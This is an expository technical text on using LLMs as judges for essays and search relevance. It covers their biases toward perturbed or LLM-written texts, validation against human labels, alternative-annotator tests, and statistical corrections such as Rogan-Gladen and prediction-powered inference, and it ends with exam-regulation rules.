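| Repeat a paragraph | Stay the same or fall |
| Replace plain words with rarer synonyms | Stay the same, unless the rubric rewards vocabulary |
| Add spelling mistakes | Fall if the rubric counts errors |
| Replace true facts with false ones | Fall if the rubric covers accuracy or the quality of evidence |
| Submit an essay on another subject | Fall to the lowest band |

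*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) applies several of these changes to short, essay-like answers graded by a scorer built on GPT-5 models. It tests meaningless padding and repeated text separately, and also tests off-topic answers and changes to spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure. The study treats the spelling test as a worst case because the errors are random and lack the patterns of human mistakes. A judge that copes with random errors should also cope with the spelling mistakes pupils actually make.

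*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) measured how well a model's grades agreed with reference grades after changes to student answers. Paraphrases and stray characters had little effect on agreement or raised it slightly. Typing errors, scanning errors and extra words lowered it, and synonyms lowered it most. In the failures that the study inspected, the synonym could change the meaning or break the grammar, so the model may have been right to mark the answer down, rather than biased towards particular words. Automatic synonym replacement is therefore a poor test for vocabulary bias unless a person checks the output.

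The direction of the length effect may also differ between tasks. GPT and Llama models without special training have tended to score short, underdeveloped essays higher than human raters do, and longer essays with minor language errors lower. The models may score essays higher for being short, or they may bunch their scores in the middle. Short essays usually get low human scores, so a judge that bunches its scores would tend to overrate them even if length had no effect on its scoring. Comparing short and long essays with the same human score would help separate the two explanations.

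### Essays written by LLMs

LLM-written essays can get almost perfect scores from an LLM judge. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the Estonian school-leaving exam, and a GPT grader with a deliberately harsh prompt scored them out of 27.

| Essays and grader | Average score |
|---|---|
| 764 student essays, human graders | 13.95 |
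| 764 student essays, harsh GPT grader | 18.2 |
| 20 GPT-4.1 essays, harsh GPT grader | 26.95 |

Nineteen of the generated essays got full marks, and the other lost one point for spelling. One human grader gave full marks to only seven student essays and the other to only two, with no essay in common. The comparison includes no human scores for GPT-4.1's essays, so it doesn't show how much the judge overrated them. The judge scored student essays about 4 points too high. Subtracting the same amount from the generated essays would leave them at nearly 23, still far above the average student, so they may have been good. The scores show that the judge couldn't tell the 20 essays apart, which would be a problem in a class where many pupils use an LLM.

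*BenGER* (2026) compares a GPT-5.4-mini judge with people on German legal problems, which require applying the law to a set of facts. The judge's average score was only 0.01 points below that of the blind reviewers, so it had almost no overall bias. But agreement was weaker on LLM-written solutions. When scoring whether the legal result was correct, the judge's correlation with the human scores was 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.62 for LLM-written ones. Legal errors may be harder to spot in fluent text. LLM-written solutions might also vary less in quality, which would make this another case of range restriction.

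Human readers can also find LLM-written essays better. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five admissions officers rated essays that were probably written half by people and half by AI. The researchers weighted seven LLM-scored aspects of quality to predict these ratings. The resulting measure had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' ratings, which leaves about half of the variation in them unexplained. By this measure, essay quality rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, especially among international applicants. The measure reflects human judgment as well as LLM scores, because the weights came from the officers' ratings. As the title indicates, AI-written essays were also penalized, so a higher quality score did not guarantee a better outcome for the applicant.

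### Are human graders any better?

Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that matching words also influence people, citing research on crowd workers and others. They add that assessors' standards shift with the documents they have already seen, while an LLM that labels each passage in a separate call avoids this problem.

Human labels are a weak test of whether a model is swayed by cues that also sway people, because shared mistakes count as agreement. If an assessor skims a passage, sees the query's words and answers "relevant", a model that makes the same mistake will raise kappa. Passages with a known right answer, such as random words with a query inserted, avoid this problem because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

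People make similar mistakes, but this does little to excuse the worst results. GPT-4 gave the top grade to about a quarter of the passages made of 100 random words, which a trained assessor would be very unlikely to do. Neither Alaofi and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues gave their altered passages to people, so the size of the difference between people and models is unknown. It could be smaller for subtler cases, such as the list of unanswered questions about business architects.

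Even at the same error rate, an LLM judge's mistakes would have different consequences from those of a team of human assessors. A judge that uses the same model and prompt for every text repeats its mistakes throughout the collection, while the assessors' mistakes vary. Anyone with access to the model can also search for wording that it overrates by trying out a text thousands of times, which a writer can't do with human assessors.

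## Checking a judge against human labels and correcting its results

Published agreement figures come from other people's texts, graders and prompts, so anyone who plans to rely on a judge needs to measure its agreement with human labels on their own material. This takes a few hundred human labels, which can also be used to correct the totals and averages computed from the judge's output.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

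The sample should come from the texts the judge will actually grade, and it needs enough cases of every label and every group of writers or queries. A random sample may contain very few cases of the rare labels or groups. One remedy is to draw equal numbers of texts the judge accepted and texts it rejected, but the error rates then need weighting. In a sample of 50 accepted and 50 rejected passages, the judge from the 100-passage example would appear to accept 91% of relevant passages and reject 65% of irrelevant ones, when the true figures are 85% and 77.5%. Counting each accepted passage 0.7 times and each rejected one 1.3 times restores the original mix and gives the right rates.

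Comparing a judge's errors between subgroups takes more human labels than people tend to expect. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 bands, then with 50 labeled essays from each of two groups, you can estimate the gap in the judge's average error only to within about ±0.27 bands, so a real gap of 0.2 bands could easily go unnoticed.

At least two people should label each text independently, because with only one human label, nobody can tell the judge's errors from the person's. The labelers should not see the judge's answer first, to avoid confirmation bias. The four auditors in the study by Fernandes and colleagues could also answer "cannot judge", which keeps forced guesses out of the reference labels.

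The next step is to split the labelled texts, use one part to choose the prompt and set the other aside until the prompt is final. Agichtein and colleagues split by whole collection. They developed their prompts on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, tried them on 2021, made final changes and then ran the frozen prompts once on each test collection.

### What 100 labels can show

The result of the test should be the full table of human labels against judge labels, along with the error rate for each label, the average difference in score and the agreement between the two people. Kappa can go next to these, with an interval. If chance agreement is treated as fixed, the standard error of kappa is roughly

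$$SE(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

The example has an observed agreement of 0.79, a chance agreement of 0.59 and a kappa of 0.49.

| Labelled passages | Standard error | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.29 to 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.43 to 0.55 |

A hundred labels are too few to tell whether the judge is poor or about as good as a second assessor. The error rates are even less certain, because only 20 of the 100 passages are relevant. Accepting 17 of those 20 is compatible with a true acceptance rate between about 64% and 95%.

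For the same reason, the texts used to choose a prompt should be separate from those used to measure its agreement with human labels. If 20 prompts all had a true kappa of 0.49 and their chance errors were independent, the best of them would show a kappa of about 0.68 on 100 passages. Prompts tested on the same passages share some of their chance errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best prompt's kappa is still too high.

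### Can the judge stand in for one of the humans?

Kappa alone can't establish whether a judge is good enough to use, because people disagree with one another too. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a yes-or-no test for this. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 texts. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares how closely the judge and that rater each match the remaining raters.

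Suppose raters A, B and C score 100 essays, and the test compares the judge's scores and A's scores with those of B and C. The judge is closer on 15 essays, A is closer on 25, and they tie on 60. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as A on 75% of the essays and A does at least as well as the judge on 85%. Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the test lets it fall short by a margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points against experts, 15 against trained raters and 10 against crowd workers. The judge wins against A if its 10-point shortfall is significantly smaller than the margin.

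With an expert margin, the judge narrowly fails this comparison (p = 0.06). The same proportions on 200 essays would give p = 0.01, and the judge would win. The procedure then repeats the comparison for raters B and C, correcting for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

Passing the test is therefore a weaker result than the name suggests. In the example, rater A was closer to the other raters more often than the judge was, but with 200 essays the judge would still win because of the margin. An exam board might reasonably want a smaller margin.

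Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten data sets, none of which contained search passages or school essays. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some prompt. Results also varied within a data set. For pictures of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour but struggled with shape, which is a reason to test each trait of an analytic rubric separately.

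The test tracks each rater individually, which is awkward when dozens of people each label a few texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the judge's label and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after, over many random resamples. Alpha may fall by at most a tenth of the humans' disagreement, which is 1 minus their alpha. If alpha is 0.60 among people, it may drop to 0.56 when the judge is included.

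One study ran 18 models on 20 data sets. With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, 71 of 201 combinations passed. Counting a judge as passing if any of its prompts passed raises the figure to 95, but it gives each judge up to five attempts. Every judge passed on a data set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on one about persuasion.

One data set, of labelled images, had known right answers. On that set, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test measures something real. The test is unreliable when the humans barely agree, because a judge that answers at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2.

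### Correcting a share

Now suppose the same judge labels a new batch of 10,000 passages and calls 50% of them relevant. As with the two search systems earlier, the apparent share is $q = f + (t-f)p$, where $p$ is the true share and $t$ and $f$ are the judge's acceptance rates for relevant and irrelevant passages. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Here that is (0.50 − 0.225)/(0.85 − 0.225) = 0.44, so about 44% of the batch is relevant. Rogan and Gladen introduced the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel when 60% of the passages are relevant. The raw figure is too high when the true share is below 60% and too low when it is above.

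The 44% inherits the uncertainty of both error rates. If people labelled $m_1$ relevant and $m_0$ irrelevant passages to measure them, and the batch has $n$ passages, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

With the example's 20 relevant and 80 irrelevant passages, the 95% interval is 30%–58%. A small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend changes it to 32%–62%. Both intervals are very wide. Labelling a million more passages with the judge would hardly narrow them, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample. Ten times as many human labels would narrow the interval to about 39%–49%.

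Dividing the human labels by Lee and colleagues' rule, into about 45 relevant and 55 irrelevant passages instead of 20 and 80, would cut the margin for this batch from 14 points to 12.

Labelling 100 random passages from the batch and ignoring the judge would give a smaller margin, about 10 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on both labels must be right at least 85% of the time on each, and at 85% the correction helps only when the share is near one half. They tested seven judges on votes between chatbot responses, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

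### When the correction fails

The formula divides by $t - f$, the gap between the two acceptance rates. If a judge accepts 55% of relevant passages and 45% of irrelevant ones, the gap is 0.1, so any error in the measured rates grows tenfold. The formula can also give an impossible result. If the judge in the earlier example had accepted 20% of a batch, the result would be −4%. This could happen by chance in a batch with almost no relevant passages, or because the acceptance rates no longer apply.

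Borrowed rates are the more dangerous problem because the error they cause isn't visible. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge whether two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered biology exam questions correctly. Gemma was the better model, and the judge's $t - f$ was only 0.09 on its answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

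| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting with shared rates made the wrong estimate nearly three times as large, and its interval clearly excluded the true value. Using separate rates avoided this, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The same could happen when comparing two search systems if the judge's errors favour one of them.

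Correcting results with shared error rates can mislead even when the rates are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models performed almost equally well and the difference in $t - f$ could have been chance, but correcting with shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, compared with 4.6 points in the raw labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

There is a way to use the judge without estimating its error rates. People label a small random sample from the batch, the judge labels everything, and the average difference on the sample corrects the judge's average on the rest:

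$$\hat{p} = \text{judge's average on the batch} + \text{average of (human − judge) on the sample}$$

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average by subtracting its average error on a sample that people have also labeled. For example, a judge might call 50% of a batch of passages relevant. If it calls 48 of 100 sampled passages relevant and people call 42 of the same 100 relevant, the judge is 6 percentage points too high, and the corrected figure for the batch is 44%. The method also works for essay scores. If the judge's average over 5,000 essays is 4.3, and on 100 of them it scored an average of 0.4 bands above the raters, the corrected average is 3.9.

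A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to make the variance as small as possible. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves the human average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all these methods. Applied to the example, with 100 human labels drawn at random from the batch, they give these margins:

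| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.7 points |
| Correction by error rates | ±12.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.7 points |

With PPI++, the 100 human labels and the judge together give an estimate about as precise as 160 human labels would alone. The judge usefully reduces the human labeling needed but is far from replacing it. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction based on error rates.

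Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a gain of the same size in product search. Adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, to 30 human annotations cut the standard error of the estimated precision over the first four results from 4.45 to 3.50. The judge labelled 60,000 queries for USD 946, but 3,000 would have worked almost as well.

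Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a live search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 judge labels. The judge's raw labels could not distinguish the versions, but the corrected figures could, and the version they ranked first raised daily sales by about 4% in a live trial. This is a single case, but few studies of LLM judges check their conclusions against anything other than labels.

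All of this assumes that the human-labelled sample is representative of the batch. Suppose the team reuses its old 100 passages, of which only 20% were relevant. The judge's figure was 15 points too high on those, so subtracting that gap turns 50% into 35%, while the older formula, which corrects by error rates, still gives 44%. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the mix of labels changes, provided the judge behaves the same way on relevant texts and on irrelevant ones as before. That assumption is doubtful for search, where a new batch may contain irrelevant passages that look much more relevant than the old ones did, so labelling a fresh sample is safer.

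PPI++ can't correct for a very poor judge either. In the biology test, it correctly showed Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true lead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends that a report state whether its figures are raw or corrected, which correction method was used, how many human labels were used, and whether those labels cover each system's outputs or only one system's. The report should also give intervals, explain which sources of random error they include, and list the judge's error rates, separately for each system in a comparison. If these rates look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of searching for the method that gives the best-looking result.

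### Other uses for human labels

Correcting a judge's results fixes the averages but doesn't change the individual labels, so a team that needs better labels has to use its human effort differently.

One option is to train a separate classifier for each topic on human labels. Gienapp and colleagues tested this in October 2025, and their classifiers agreed with the assessors far better than prompted judges did. Increasing the human labels per topic from 64 to 256 raised alpha from 0.81 to 0.88. When used to rank systems, the classifiers had a clear advantage on measures covering the top 50 results, but it was not always significant for the top 10. Gienapp and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 labels per topic, or 5,000 to 10,000 for a collection of 50 topics. At TREC-8's cost of 17 cents per label, that is about USD 850 to 1,700. Each classifier works only for its own topic, and a search system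 must not use a classifier that will later help score it.

The comparison was uneven because the prompted judges saw at most eight labels per topic. Agichtein and colleagues gave 16 labels per topic to each of three methods: a classifier of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a method in which Claude Opus 5.5 writes three short programs per topic to do the grading. The table shows each method's agreement with the assessors, measured by alpha over all the grades.

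| Collection | Classifier | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Deep Learning 2022 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Deep Learning 2023 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Robust04 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

With so few labels, the classifier trailed Sonnet on five of the seven collections. It did worst on Robust04, where more than half of its training labels were "relevant" but only 3.5% of the documents were, so it labeled far too many documents relevant. The programs did well and cost USD 0.17 to 0.49 per topic to write. However, the researchers picked the 16 passages so that every grade was represented, which requires knowing the grades in advance. When they used the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest, the programs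 were hardly better than those written without labels.

Human review of selected cases suits teams that have few human labels per topic. Saha and colleagues describe a scheme by Takehi and others that uses a few human grades to estimate how much to trust each of the judge's labels, then sends the doubtful ones to people. Its value depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong, and small models often aren't.

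A cruder rule is to have people recheck every passage the judge accepts. In the 100-passage example, they would relabel 35 passages and remove 18 of the 21 errors, while relabelling 35 random passages would remove about 7. The other three errors, relevant passages that the judge rejected, would remain. The rechecked passages also aren't the random sample that a correction needs, so people would still have to check some passages chosen at random.

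Voting among several judges needs no human labels, but the gains are modest, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the judges share. Calderon and colleagues found that votes across models and prompts did no better than one model with four worked examples. In the larger test by Omar and colleagues, a vote over three prompts passed in 41% of cases, compared with 37% for the plain prompt.

### After a model update

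Updating the model can change the judge's error rates, even if the prompt stays the same. Suppose an update makes the example judge stricter, so that it accepts 80% of relevant passages and 10% of irrelevant ones. In a batch that is still 44% relevant, it now accepts 40.8%. Anyone who applies the old error rates will estimate that only (0.408 − 0.225)/0.625, or 29%, of the passages are relevant, and may conclude that search quality has fallen sharply.

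Rechecking the judge when its model is updated takes little work, because the human labels remain valid. Running the new version on the same labelled texts gives new error rates, and comparing the two versions text by text shows which labels changed and whether they moved towards the human ones. This is best done before the switch, while the old version is still available. If the update also leads to a new prompt, the final check needs texts that weren't used to choose that prompt, so a team that updates often should keep adding newly labelled ones. Gienapp and colleagues count stability as an advantage of trained classifiers, which change only when their owners decide to change them.

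### Rules for examinations

If a judge is 0.4 bands too generous on average, subtracting 0.4 corrects the mean for the year but still leaves some pupils graded a band too low. The corrected mean doesn't help those pupils, which is the practical reason for keeping a person involved in every grade that counts.

In 2024 Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules. That wording does not rule out using AI as a second marker or to check human markers. The American GRE already includes a machine score in its essay grade.

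The European Union's AI Act classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which subjects them to requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027.
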